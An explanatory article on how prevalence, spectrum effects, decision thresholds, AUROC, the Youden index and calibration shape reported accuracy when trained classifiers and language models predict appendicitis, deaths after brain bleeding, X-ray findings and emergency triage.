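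The hybrid has the opposite problem, but its measured accuracy doesn't show it. Accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 80.7% between the hospitals, but at a constant prevalence of 43% it would have fallen to 62.4%, putting the hybrid sixth, below every LLM-only system except OASST-Pythia. It kept first place in Düsseldorf because it flagged most children and most children there had appendicitis.

The 43% is not Regensburg's usual rate either. Chadaga, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *An interpretable and transparent machine learning framework for appendicitis detection*, counted 465 cases among the 782 children in the public version of the Regensburg data, or 59%. If Bateni and Abdolali used the same labels, about 65% of their training children had appendicitis, compared with 43% of their test children. A random sample of 202 would be expected to include about 120 cases and would be extremely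 unlikely to include only 86. Bateni and Abdolali do not explain how they divided the children. With the Düsseldorf rates and a prevalence of 59%, GPT-5.5 would still be ahead of the hybrid, but only by 74.1% to 71.6%.

The difference between training and test children may also explain why the hybrid's risk scores were too high in Regensburg. Bateni and Abdolali found that the scores there differed from the observed frequency of appendicitis by about 17 percentage points on average. They reduced the gap to about 4 points by adjusting the scale of the scores, but they fitted and tested the adjustment on the same children.

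### Why sensitivity and specificity changed

A system's rates can change along with prevalence, as they did between the two hospitals. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) use the term "spectrum effect" for the way a test's performance varies with the mix of patients. Patients close to the boundary between healthy and ill are the easiest to misclassify, so a test will make more errors in a group with many of them than in a group of clearly ill and clearly healthy people.

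One of their examples is a pregnancy test. It would look better in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either well into pregnancy or not pregnant and there with a friend, than in the general population, where some women are only a few days pregnant. They also simulated a test for a disease that 20% of people had. When everyone's true values followed a single bell curve, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. When the values formed two well-separated groups, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, at the same prevalence.

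The mix of children differed between the two hospitals. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) compared the 301 children from Düsseldorf with 430 earlier patients from Regensburg. Family doctors and pediatricians around Düsseldorf tended to refer children to the surgeons once appendicitis was fairly clear, while the specialist children's hospital in Regensburg also admitted children with unexplained pain for observation. The Düsseldorf data cover part of the COVID-19 pandemic, when families may have waited longer before seeking care.

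As a result, 64% of the Düsseldorf children had signs of peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining, compared with 38% in Regensburg. The median level of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, was 19 mg/l compared with 7 mg/l. This is partly because more of the Düsseldorf children had appendicitis. But children without appendicitis who had passed a strict referral filter probably also looked more like real cases than the children Regensburg admitted for observation. This would make appendicitis harder to rule out and reduce specificity.

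The spectrum effect is probably only part of the explanation. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point by which prevalence rose. Prevalence was 34 points higher in Düsseldorf, so the expected fall in specificity was 3 to 17 points, but the hybrid's specificity fell by 36. Sensitivity rises with prevalence in Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations, whereas the hybrid's fell slightly. GPT-5.5 and o3-pro had lower sensitivity and higher specificity in Düsseldorf, which is the opposite of the spectrum effect on both measures.

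Missing information could explain some of this. Doctors recorded a visible appendix on ultrasound for 65% of the children in Regensburg but only 24% in Düsseldorf. In the original Regensburg study, *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Diagnosis, Management and Severity*, Marcinkevics, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2021) found that removing the ultrasound features reduced the AUROC of their best models from 0.96 to 0.85. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen child with appendicitis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen child without it. A language model might diagnose appendicitis less often when a note does not describe the appendix, but Bateni and Abdolali did not test this.

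Extracting features from notes does not seem to have caused the hybrid's loss of specificity. Bateni and Abdolali also trained five types of classifier directly on the hospital tables, and all five lost specificity in Düsseldorf. XGBoost's specificity fell from 82.6% to 46.5%. In the 2025 study by Marcinkevičs and colleagues, the AUROC of a random forest fell from 0.96 in Regensburg to 0.85 in Düsseldorf. Adding 80% of the Düsseldorf children to the training data raised the AUROC only to 0.87 on the remaining children. Trained models can lose much of their performance in a new hospital, and retraining on a few hundred local patients may not restore it.

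### The same notes in a different order

Bateni and Abdolali also tested whether the order of information mattered. They swapped the two halves of the text for each child, had a language model rewrite the result as a new note, and gave these notes to all seven systems.

| Accuracy | Regensburg, original | Regensburg, swapped | Düsseldorf, original | Düsseldorf, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP (hybrid) | 85.1% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 76.4% |
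| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 79.7% |
| o3-pro | 75.2% | 51.5% | 72.4% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% | 58.4% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| OASST-Pythia | 43.6% | 44.6% | 73.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 66.3% | 47.5% | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| MedGemma | 73.8% | 51.5% | 64.8% | 70.1% |

The Regensburg results support the paper's conclusion that the hybrid is more robust. It lost about 4 points, while five of the six LLM-only systems lost between 11 and 24. In Düsseldorf, all six LLM-only systems became more accurate and the hybrid became less accurate, so GPT-5.5 and o3-pro overtook it. The hybrid classified 230 children there correctly, as many as the always-positive rule.

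GPT-5.5 flagged 162 children in Düsseldorf with the original notes and 209 with the swapped ones. Its sensitivity rose from 66% to 82% and its specificity fell from 86% to 72%, so its balanced accuracy barely changed. The swap mostly made it more likely to diagnose appendicitis, which raises accuracy when 76% of the children have it. The prevalence at which GPT-5.5 and the hybrid are equally accurate rose from 63% to 82%, passing Düsseldorf's 76%, so changing the order within each note changed which system was more accurate there.

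### Notes, labels and inputs

Both hospitals had released only tables, so Bateni and Abdolali created the notes by inserting each child's values into a template and having Llama-3.1-8B rewrite the text in the first person. They checked 31 of the Regensburg notes by hand and found errors in 3.4% of the features, mostly omissions and contradictions. Doctors' notes have abbreviations, typing errors and missing details, so the extraction step would probably make more mistakes with them. Llama also extracted the features from notes it had written itself, which may have made its task easier.

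The rewriting may have affected the systems differently. Bateni and Abdolali's example note gives a count of 7.7 white blood cells per microliter instead of 7.7 thousand. The error does not affect the classifier, which receives the number 7.7 and takes its input in thousands. A language model that makes the diagnosis itself could take the count literally.

The hybrid also used information that a doctor would not have at the time of diagnosis. Its 36 features include length of stay, which the data's public page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Regensburg Pediatric Appendicitis* (2023), defines as the length of the hospital stay. This is unknown until the child goes home, and children who have surgery are likely to stay longer. Chadaga and colleagues found that it was one of the most influential features when they trained models on the Regensburg data. The original Regensburg models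 used only features measured before treatment. *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Complicated Appendicitis*, a study of 152 children in Jeddah, also left out the actual length of stay. The hybrid's Regensburg results may therefore be too good, and Bateni and Abdolali do not report how it performs without length of stay.

The labels could also favor the hybrid. For children who had surgery, pathologists confirmed appendicitis by examining the removed tissue. For the others, the Regensburg researchers counted a child as having appendicitis if a standard clinical score was at least 4 and the appendix was at least 6 mm wide. The hybrid's inputs include both the score and the width, so its classifier could partly learn this rule. The rule applied to the 62% of children in the original Regensburg study who did not have surgery, but to only about 20% in Düsseldorf. Bašković and Pogorelić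 (2026) warn in *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* that differences in labelling alone can produce apparent differences in performance between appendicitis studies.

It is unclear which classifier produced the hybrid's Düsseldorf results. Bateni and Abdolali write that the system uses XGBoost, but its four counts in Düsseldorf are identical to those they report for LightGBM, a similar program, run directly on the hospital's tables. XGBoost had different counts in that test, with 19 missed cases and 38 false alarms. A hybrid that extracts its features from rewritten notes would be unlikely to match LightGBM's counts by chance, so either it used LightGBM in Düsseldorf or someone copied the wrong row. With the XGBoost counts, the hybrid would move from fifth to fourth on balanced accuracy, and its break-even prevalence with GPT-5.5 would be 61% instead of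 63%.

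## Decision thresholds and the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity

A decision threshold turns a risk score into a yes or a no. Researchers choose the threshold, often by leaving it at 0.5, and their choice determines how many patients the system flags. Lowering it catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. Swapping the halves of each note had the same effect on GPT-5.5's predictions in Düsseldorf.

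### Moving the threshold

In an invented example, a model scores ten patients. The four who die have scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.58 and 0.22, and the six who survive have scores of 0.66, 0.40, 0.31, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.04.

| Flag scores of at least | Deaths flagged, of 4 | Survivors flagged, of 6 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 83% | 70% |
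| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 50% | 70% |

Lowering the threshold can only add patients to the flagged group. Each added patient raises sensitivity if positive and lowers specificity if negative. Changing the threshold therefore cannot improve both measures at once, which would require the model to rank the patients better. If the model had scored all four patients who died above all six survivors, some threshold would have separated the two groups without error.

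### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a model's results at every threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the share of negative patients flagged, which is 1 minus specificity, on the horizontal axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the model flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where the model flags everybody. As the threshold falls, the curve goes up a step for each positive patient newly flagged and right a step for each negative one. Random scores give a line close to the diagonal, and a good model's curve rises steeply toward the top left corner.

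The area under this curve, called the AUROC, is the probability that a random positive patient has a higher score than a random negative one. In the example, the four deaths and six survivors form 24 pairs. The patients who died with scores of 0.92 and 0.81 rank above all six survivors, the one with 0.58 ranks above five, and the one with 0.22 ranks above three. The patient who died therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83.

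AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, although a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nobody. Adding more survivors with the same distribution of scores would also leave it unchanged, so it does not depend on prevalence. This makes AUROC useful for comparing how well two models rank the same patients.

AUROC does not measure performance at a particular threshold, so it does not show how many cases a model will miss in use or how often its alarms will be correct. Nor does it show whether a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk. It averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that no hospital would use. Two models can have the same AUROC even if one is better for a ward that can tolerate few false alarms and the other is better for a ward that must miss almost no cases.

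A language model that replies only yes or no has a single point on the ROC graph. Joining that point to the two corners with straight lines gives an area equal to the model's balanced accuracy. In the example, yes/no answers at a threshold of 0.50 would give an area of 0.79, while the full scores give 0.83. A yes/no system therefore tends to be at a disadvantage when its area is compared with a trained model's AUROC.

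### What the Youden index picks

Researchers who want a single threshold often choose the one with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. W. J. Youden proposed the index in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, and Peirce had earlier proposed the same quantity for tornado forecasts. In the ten-patient example, the highest Youden index is 0.58, at a threshold of 0.50.

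The threshold that maximizes Youden's index depends on a particular weighting of missed cases against false alarms, although studies often call it optimal without qualification. In a test set with P positive and N negative patients, flagging one more positive patient raises the index by 1/P, and flagging one more negative patient lowers it by 1/N. Lowering the threshold therefore improves the index as long as it adds fewer than N/P false alarms per extra case caught. Accuracy improves only if it adds fewer than one false alarm per extra case.

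Choosing the threshold that maximizes the Youden index means accepting up to four false alarms for each extra case detected if 20% of patients are positive, and up to 49 if 2% are. If 80% are positive, it means accepting up to four missed cases to avoid one false alarm. The proportion of positive patients in the test set determines this trade-off, regardless of how harmful a missed case or a false alarm is.

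The same reasoning shows where the threshold should fall if the scores are accurate probabilities. Among patients with a score of s, there are (1 − s)/s negatives for each positive. Lowering the threshold stops improving the index when this ratio reaches N/P, which happens when s equals the prevalence, and stops improving accuracy when s reaches 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore a natural choice only if the scores are accurate probabilities and false positives and false negatives matter equally.

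### XGBoost and GPT on patients with bleeding in the brain

Kuo and colleagues compared a trained model with a language model, first at a shared threshold and then at separate ones. Their test set had 435 patients with bleeding in the brain, of whom 86 (19.8%) died in hospital. The trained model was an XGBoost classifier from an earlier paper by the same hospital group. The language model was GPT-5.3 Instant, which they used through the ChatGPT website in March 2026. They pasted in the instructions and submitted all 435 patients as one table, and ChatGPT returned the table with a probability of death for each patient.

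They repeated this with four prompts: zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought, and few-shot with chain-of-thought. The table below shows the results at a threshold of 0.5. The numbers of missed deaths and false alarms are calculated from the published rates. Those rates fit 350 survivors, one more than the study's totals imply.

| Threshold 0.5 | Missed deaths | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Break-even prevalence with XGBoost |
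|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 36 | 17 | 58.1% | 95.1% | 87.8% | – |
| GPT, zero-shot | 3 | 154 | 96.5% | 56.0% | 64.0% | 50% |
| GPT, few-shot | 1 | 217 | 98.8% | 38.0% | 50.0% | 58% |
| GPT, few-shot with chain-of-thought | 9 | 115 | 89.5% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 47% |
| GPT, chain-of-thought | 9 | 123 | 89.5% | 64.9% | 69.7% | 49% |
| Always-negative rule | 86 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 80.2% | – |

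XGBoost is much more accurate than GPT, which is less accurate than the always-negative rule with every prompt. However, GPT is much more sensitive, and XGBoost misses 36 of the 86 deaths. XGBoost and zero-shot GPT would be equally accurate at a prevalence of 0.391 / (0.391 + 0.384), or about 50%.

XGBoost's accuracy was 24 points higher than zero-shot GPT's largely because only a fifth of the patients died. On a balanced test set, with the same sensitivity and specificity, XGBoost would score 76.6% and zero-shot GPT 76.3%, and both chain-of-thought prompts would score slightly higher than XGBoost. If 60% of the patients died, zero-shot GPT would score 80% and XGBoost 73%.

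Few hospitals would see a death rate that high. Yap, Tu and colleagues (2025) put early deaths from this kind of bleeding at 30 to 40% in the paper that introduced the XGBoost model, *Developing a high-performance AI model for spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage mortality prediction*. At a death rate of 40%, XGBoost would still be more accurate, at 80% compared with 72%.

### The same systems at their own thresholds

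Kuo and colleagues then gave each system a separate threshold, which they describe as derived from the Youden index.

| Separate thresholds | Threshold | Missed deaths | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.16 | 15 | 60 | 82.6% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 0.913 |
| GPT, zero-shot | 0.86 | 21 | 84 | 75.6% | 76.0% | 75.9% | 0.874 |
| GPT, few-shot | 0.86 | 21 | 85 | 75.6% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 0.861 |
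| GPT, few-shot with chain-of-thought | 0.74 | 22 | 85 | 74.4% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 0.864 |
| GPT, chain-of-thought | 0.88 | 21 | 88 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 0.868 |

XGBoost now has higher sensitivity and specificity than GPT, so at these thresholds it would be more accurate at any prevalence. It misses about six fewer deaths and raises at least 24 fewer false alarms. Its AUROC is also higher than GPT's with every prompt.

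The four prompts' accuracies ranged from 50% to 72% at the shared threshold of 0.5, but they range only from 75.0% to 75.9% here. The prompts had little effect on how well GPT ranked the patients, but a large effect on how many patients scored above 0.5.

The same threshold can put two systems at different operating points. At a threshold of 0.5, XGBoost flagged 67 patients and zero-shot GPT flagged 237. It is fairer to set each system's threshold to reach the same sensitivity and then compare specificities. The two chain-of-thought prompts happened to have the same sensitivity at 0.5, 89.5%, and adding examples raised specificity only from 64.9% to 67.1%.

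XGBoost's accuracy fell from 87.8% at a threshold of 0.5 to 82.8% at its separate, lower threshold. At the lower threshold, the model caught 21 more deaths and raised 43 more false alarms, about two for each extra death. This change lowers accuracy but raises the Youden index, which at this prevalence improves as long as there are fewer than four extra false alarms for each extra death caught. Most intensive-care doctors would probably accept the trade-off, though that depends on what staff do when an alarm sounds.

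### How far the brain-haemorrhage results can be trusted

The researchers probably chose the thresholds to make sensitivity and specificity nearly equal, as they are in every row of the second table. The thresholds do not seem to maximize the Youden index. For zero-shot GPT, the index is 0.525 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.516 at 0.86. The chain-of-thought prompts also have a higher index at 0.5, and with added examples the values are 0.566 and 0.501.

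XGBoost is better on both rates only at these thresholds. GPT with examples and chain-of-thought had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 67.1% at a threshold of 0.5. Its sensitivity was higher than that of XGBoost at 0.16 and its specificity was lower, so the two would be equally accurate at a prevalence of about 70%. XGBoost's higher AUROC makes it likely to be the better model at most thresholds. But Kuo and colleagues do not report its specificity at a sensitivity of 90% or 95%, the levels a hospital would use if it wanted to miss very few deaths.

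The researchers also seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same patients they used to measure performance. GPT scored only the 435 test patients, so its thresholds must have come from them. XGBoost's threshold came from the earlier paper, in which Yap and colleagues reported the same sensitivity and specificity on the same test patients without explaining how they set the threshold. A threshold set on the training patients would be unlikely to give a sensitivity and specificity within half a point of each other on the test patients.

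Choosing a threshold this way makes the results look somewhat better than they would be on new patients. All five sets of results share the problem, so it probably affects the comparison less than it affects the individual figures. Zero-shot GPT needs no training, but finding a sensible cut-off for it, here 0.86, still required a set of patients whose outcomes were known. The 1,016 training patients could have served this purpose, but Kuo and colleagues did not have GPT score them.

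Every example patient in the few-shot prompts had died. Kuo and colleagues suggest that this may have led GPT to predict death more often, which would fit the few-shot prompt's 217 false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. The study therefore can't separate the effect of giving examples from the effect of using only patients who died.

Each prompt also produced only one set of scores, so the study does not show how much the scores would vary between runs. Because each run covered all 435 patients at once, a patient's score could have depended on the other patients in the table. The website did not show the exact version of the model, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

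Kuo and colleagues did not analyze calibration, and they caution that the thresholds do not prove GPT's probabilities were wrong, but the counts suggest that the probabilities were too high. Of the 237 patients with a zero-shot score of at least 0.5, 35% died. If the probabilities had been accurate, at least half would be expected to die. Of the 67 patients XGBoost scored that high, 75% died.

GPT's weaker ranking may reflect a lack of experience with these hospitals' patients. XGBoost relied most on whether the patient needed drugs to raise blood pressure, whether the eyes opened, and whether the pupils reacted to light. The movement score had little influence on XGBoost, but GPT placed it among the more important measurements when the researchers separately instructed it to rank all 18. The two rankings agreed only modestly, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.47, where 1 would mean the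 same order. However, GPT's ranking may not describe how it arrived at its probabilities.

### A head-injury study with the opposite tendency

The same hospital group had earlier built models to predict death after a head injury. *A Computer-Assisted System for Early Mortality Risk Prediction* (Tu, Nyam and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 18,249 adults who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals in Taiwan. Only 266 of them died. The test set had 80 deaths and 5,395 survivors, so predicting survival for every patient would have been 98.5% accurate.

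One of the six models was a support vector machine, which separates two groups of patients by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. It had an AUROC of 0.920, a sensitivity of 86.2% and a specificity of 86.5%. These rates are better than XGBoost's for bleeding in the brain, but deaths were so rare that only 8.7% of the patients the support vector machine flagged died. It flagged about 800 patients, including 69 of the 80 who died.

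Tu and colleagues write that they used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. But their random forest had a sensitivity and specificity of 80.0%, and their neural network had 82.5% for both. Matching rates in both models would be a strange coincidence at a fixed threshold, so they may have adjusted some thresholds to make the two rates equal.

In 2026, the group compared the support vector machine with GPT-5 on this cohort, using the same four kinds of prompt. As in the brain-haemorrhage study, the prompts gave very different results at a threshold of 0.5 and more similar ones after the group adjusted each threshold to bring sensitivity and specificity closer together. The support vector machine again performed at least as well as every prompt.

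However, at a threshold of 0.5, GPT often did the opposite. With chain-of-thought alone, GPT-5 had very high specificity and missed more deaths than with any other prompt. Its adjusted threshold was about 0.06, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.3 Instant in the brain-haemorrhage study. With the few-shot prompt, GPT-5 also missed many deaths at 0.5, and its adjusted threshold was about 0.26. Only the prompt that combined examples with chain-of-thought gave very high sensitivity and low specificity.

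The few-shot examples in this study were also all deaths. If such examples always pushed GPT toward predicting death, the few-shot prompt should have had high sensitivity here too. The death-only examples therefore do not fully explain the brain-haemorrhage result, although the two studies used different versions of GPT and very different patients.

The studies also differ on ranking. The few-shot prompt's AUROC for head injuries was 0.919, almost the same as the support vector machine's 0.920, while XGBoost was clearly ahead for bleeding in the brain. The researchers ran each head-injury prompt five times and found little variation, so chance differences between runs are less likely to explain the gaps between prompts, at least for that model and those patients.

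The few-shot prompt also had high accuracy at 0.5, but mainly because it rarely predicted death in a group where 98.5% survived.

### When most patients have the outcome

Choosing a threshold with the Youden index can also lower accuracy when the outcome is common. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with a trained model on 175 patients at a Japanese hospital. The outcome was death or significant disability at discharge, which 139 patients (79.4%) had. The language models received clinical measurements and a few brain scan images chosen by a radiology technologist.

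All three systems ranked the patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.85 for both GPT-5 and the trained model. At their Youden thresholds, the trained model had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 94%, and GPT-5 had 68% and 92%. The three systems' sensitivities and specificities imply accuracies of about 70% to 77%, all below the 79.4% that labeling every patient positive would achieve. The Youden thresholds missed many positive patients to avoid a few false positives, because each of the 36 negative patients counted almost four times as much in the index as a positive one.

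The thresholds were 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and 0.46 for GPT-5. If the models' scores had been accurate probabilities, both thresholds should have been near 0.79. Matsumoto found that both models tended to underestimate the risk, whereas GPT-5.3 Instant seems to have overestimated the risk of death in Taiwan. A threshold that works for one GPT model and one outcome therefore can't simply be reused for another, even for the same disease.

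The thresholds were also uncertain within this one study. When Matsumoto repeatedly resampled the 175 patients, GPT-4.1's best threshold mostly fell between 0.50 and 0.73. The model's sensitivity ranged from 54% to 89%, and its specificity from 70% to 100%.

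## What determines how readily a language model says yes

A language model that replies only yes or no also has a threshold, which results from its training and the wording of the prompt. Nobody chose this threshold, and it can be far from the one a hospital would want. In 2026, several research groups measured these thresholds on X-rays, emergency cases and hospital records, and tried to move them by changing the cut-off, the prompt or the model.

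### Three ways to get a prediction

The simplest way to get a prediction from a language model is to instruct it to answer yes or no. Its answers across all patients give one sensitivity and one specificity. To get a different pair, researchers have to change the prompt or the model and repeat the prediction for every patient.

Researchers can also have the model write a probability, as Kuo and colleagues did for bleeding in the brain, and then apply any threshold to the numbers. This helps only if the numbers differ between patients, because no threshold can separate patients with identical scores. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, had MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, write the probability of glaucoma for photographs of the retina. The AUROC was exactly 0.500 with no margin of error, apparently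 because the model wrote the same number for every image.

The third way is to read the model's probabilities directly. A language model produces text by giving a probability to every word that could come next. Wienholt and colleagues gave the model an image and a question with a one-word answer, and looked up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the model wrote anything. The score is the share that goes to "yes":

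score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.3, "no" has 0.5 and all other words share the remaining 0.2, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. A model that always writes the more probable of the two words answers yes when the score is above 0.5, so here it answers no. This is equivalent to applying a threshold of 0.5 to the score. Researchers who have the scores can choose a different threshold.

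A threshold works only if researchers can see the model's probabilities, which companies that offer models online may not reveal. Wienholt and colleagues also expect that if a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning will skew the probability of the final word, which would make a threshold less useful.

On five of the six sets of images, MedGemma-27B ranked patients better by this score than by a written probability. On chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.819 for the score and 0.743 for the written probability. Studies outside medicine disagree about which is better. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the better method can change with the way researchers measure confidence, even when the answers are the same.

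### Thresholds from 0.005 to 0.9 on the same X-rays

The chest X-rays came from CheXpert, a public collection. Wienholt and colleagues chose the threshold for each finding that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity on 234 images, then measured the results on 668 others.

| Finding | AUROC | Sensitivity and specificity at 0.5 | Chosen threshold | Sensitivity and specificity there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
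| No finding (a normal X-ray) | 0.921 | 0% and 100% | 0.005 | 94.5% and 69.6% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.902 | 70.0% and 90.0% | 0.072 | 85.0% and 79.2% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 0.855 | 99.4% and 10.8% | 0.899 | 74.0% and 81.9% |

For "no finding", the positive patients are the ones with normal X-rays. The model answered no for every image, so its answers identified none of them. Yet its scores ranked normal X-rays above abnormal ones 92% of the time, and a threshold of 0.005 identified most of the normal X-rays. For support devices, the model answered yes for almost every patient. No single threshold would have worked for both findings, although the model, the images and the form of the question were the same.

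For 11 of 13 findings, the best threshold was below 0.5. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the model to answer no if the evidence was indeterminate. The thresholds are also uncertain, because the 234 images included few examples of the rarer findings. The images included no fractures, so Wienholt and colleagues could not set a threshold for that finding.

Changing the threshold does not help when a model's scores do not rank patients with the condition above those without it. MedGemma-27B's score for the retinal photographs had an average AUROC of 0.494, no better than guessing. Gemma-3-27B, the general-purpose model with the same architecture, had 0.535 on the chest X-rays, compared with 0.819 for MedGemma. That gap is a difference in skill that changing the threshold would not remove.

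Some developers now train models to return probabilities without writing text. One such model is Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested it on 37 datasets and concluded that its yes/no probabilities still needed tuned thresholds. Tuning raised its F1 score for finding unfair clauses in terms of service from 0.50 to 0.75. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) compares several such models on examination questions and case descriptions. At the same threshold, one model's accepted answers contained more errors than another's, so a threshold has to be set for each model as well as for each task.

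Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, found a similar result when they tested an open model of this kind on medical records from MIMIC-IV. The model ranked patients by risk of death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for XGBoost, but its probabilities differed from the observed death rates by 0.286 on average. Only a few percent of admissions in that database end in death, so errors this large must mostly be overestimates. Adjusting the scores with two parameters, fitted on 50 to 200 patients whose outcomes were known, reduced the gap to 0.007 without changing the ranking. The AUROC is weaker evidence of how well the model would rank patients at other hospitals, because the researchers had also adapted it on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV.

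### An emergency test in which accuracy favors missed cases

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, would send the right people to an emergency department. They used written cases rather than real patients, and created 16 versions of each by varying race, gender, a remark that could sway the answer, and an obstacle to getting care. The tool had to reply with one letter, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now.

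Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalyzed the results as a yes/no prediction. As the original study did, they left out 384 cases for which doctors accepted either an emergency visit or an appointment within two days. Of the remaining 576 cases, 64 were emergencies. ChatGPT Health sent 31 of the 64 emergencies (48%) and about 10% of the other 512 cases to the emergency department.

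Yamin and colleagues then tested several models directly on the cases. By default, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms on 12% to 28% of the other cases. The table compares the tool with two illustrative systems at the ends of these ranges. The tool's false alarm figure is a minimum, calculated from the original study's supplement. The last column counts each missed emergency as five false alarms.

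| 64 emergencies among 576 cases | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost at 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 33 | 50 | 85.6% | 215 |
| Catches 94%, 12% false alarms | 4 | 61 | 88.7% | 81 |
| Catches 100%, 28% false alarms | 0 | 143 | 75.2% | 143 |
| Always-negative rule | 64 | 0 | 88.9% | 320 |

ChatGPT Health is about 10 points more accurate than a system that catches every emergency, and a rule that sends nobody to the emergency department is more accurate than either. Only 11% of the cases were emergencies, so the system's 93 extra false alarms lower its accuracy more than the 33 extra emergencies it catches raise it. It would be more accurate than ChatGPT Health if more than about 26% of cases were emergencies. At 11%, it is still the better choice if a missed emergency counts for more than 93 / 33, or about 2.8, false alarms.

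### Implied cost ratios

The number of false alarms that one missed emergency is worth is the cost ratio, and it determines the threshold. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed emergency costs r, and a patient has a probability p of needing emergency care. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p × r. Sending the patient in has an expected cost of 1 − p. Sending the patient in is cheaper when p × r is larger than 1 − p, which happens when:

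p > 1 / (1 + r)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, r is 10 and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold is 17% when r is 5, and 50% when r is 1, which is the weighting that accuracy uses. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, r is 0.1 and the threshold is 91%.

Yamin and colleagues ran this calculation backwards to find the cost ratio that best described each model's decisions. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a yes or no on going to the emergency department. They then fitted a curve relating the yes/no answers to the probabilities and found the probability t at which yes and no were equally likely. The implied cost ratio is (1 − t) / t, so a model with t = 20% has an implied ratio of 4. For most models, a rule with one threshold matched between 80% and 100%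 of decisions.

An implied cost ratio describes how a model behaves, whether or not the model weighed any costs. Asking the model does not reveal this ratio. In an earlier study of four diagnostic tasks, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models which cost ratios they would use. Those ratios predicted only 24% to 60% of the models' decisions, while ratios calculated from the decisions themselves predicted 61% to 82%.

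When not told how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, the models in the triage study gave moderate to strong weight to catching emergencies. How much weight varied between models, and between settings of the same model that allow more or less reasoning before the answer. A hospital that upgrades its model or changes this setting could therefore unintentionally change how many patients it sends to the emergency department.

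### Stating the costs in the prompt

The researchers also tried to set the ratio through the prompt. They stated the cost of each error, for example 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and instructed the model to minimize the expected cost. They tested seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and compared each with the ratio that the model's decisions implied.

| Model | Response to the stated ratio |
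|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with little or no reasoning | Barely moved |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction but by less than requested, especially at extreme ratios |

Stating the probability threshold instead of the costs gave similar results. A cost prompt can therefore move the threshold when a model gives only yes/no answers, but a hospital would have to check that its model responds as intended. Yamin, Tang and colleagues had found cost prompts less reliable with older models. In their tests, the implied ratios moved away from the requested value in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

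The formula also assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, but most models in the triage study were poorly calibrated. If a model's estimates are too high, a threshold of 9% will flag more patients than a ratio of 10 justifies. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital collect a modest number of local cases, have doctors review them, and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors on those cases. This would take far fewer labelled patients than training a model from scratch.

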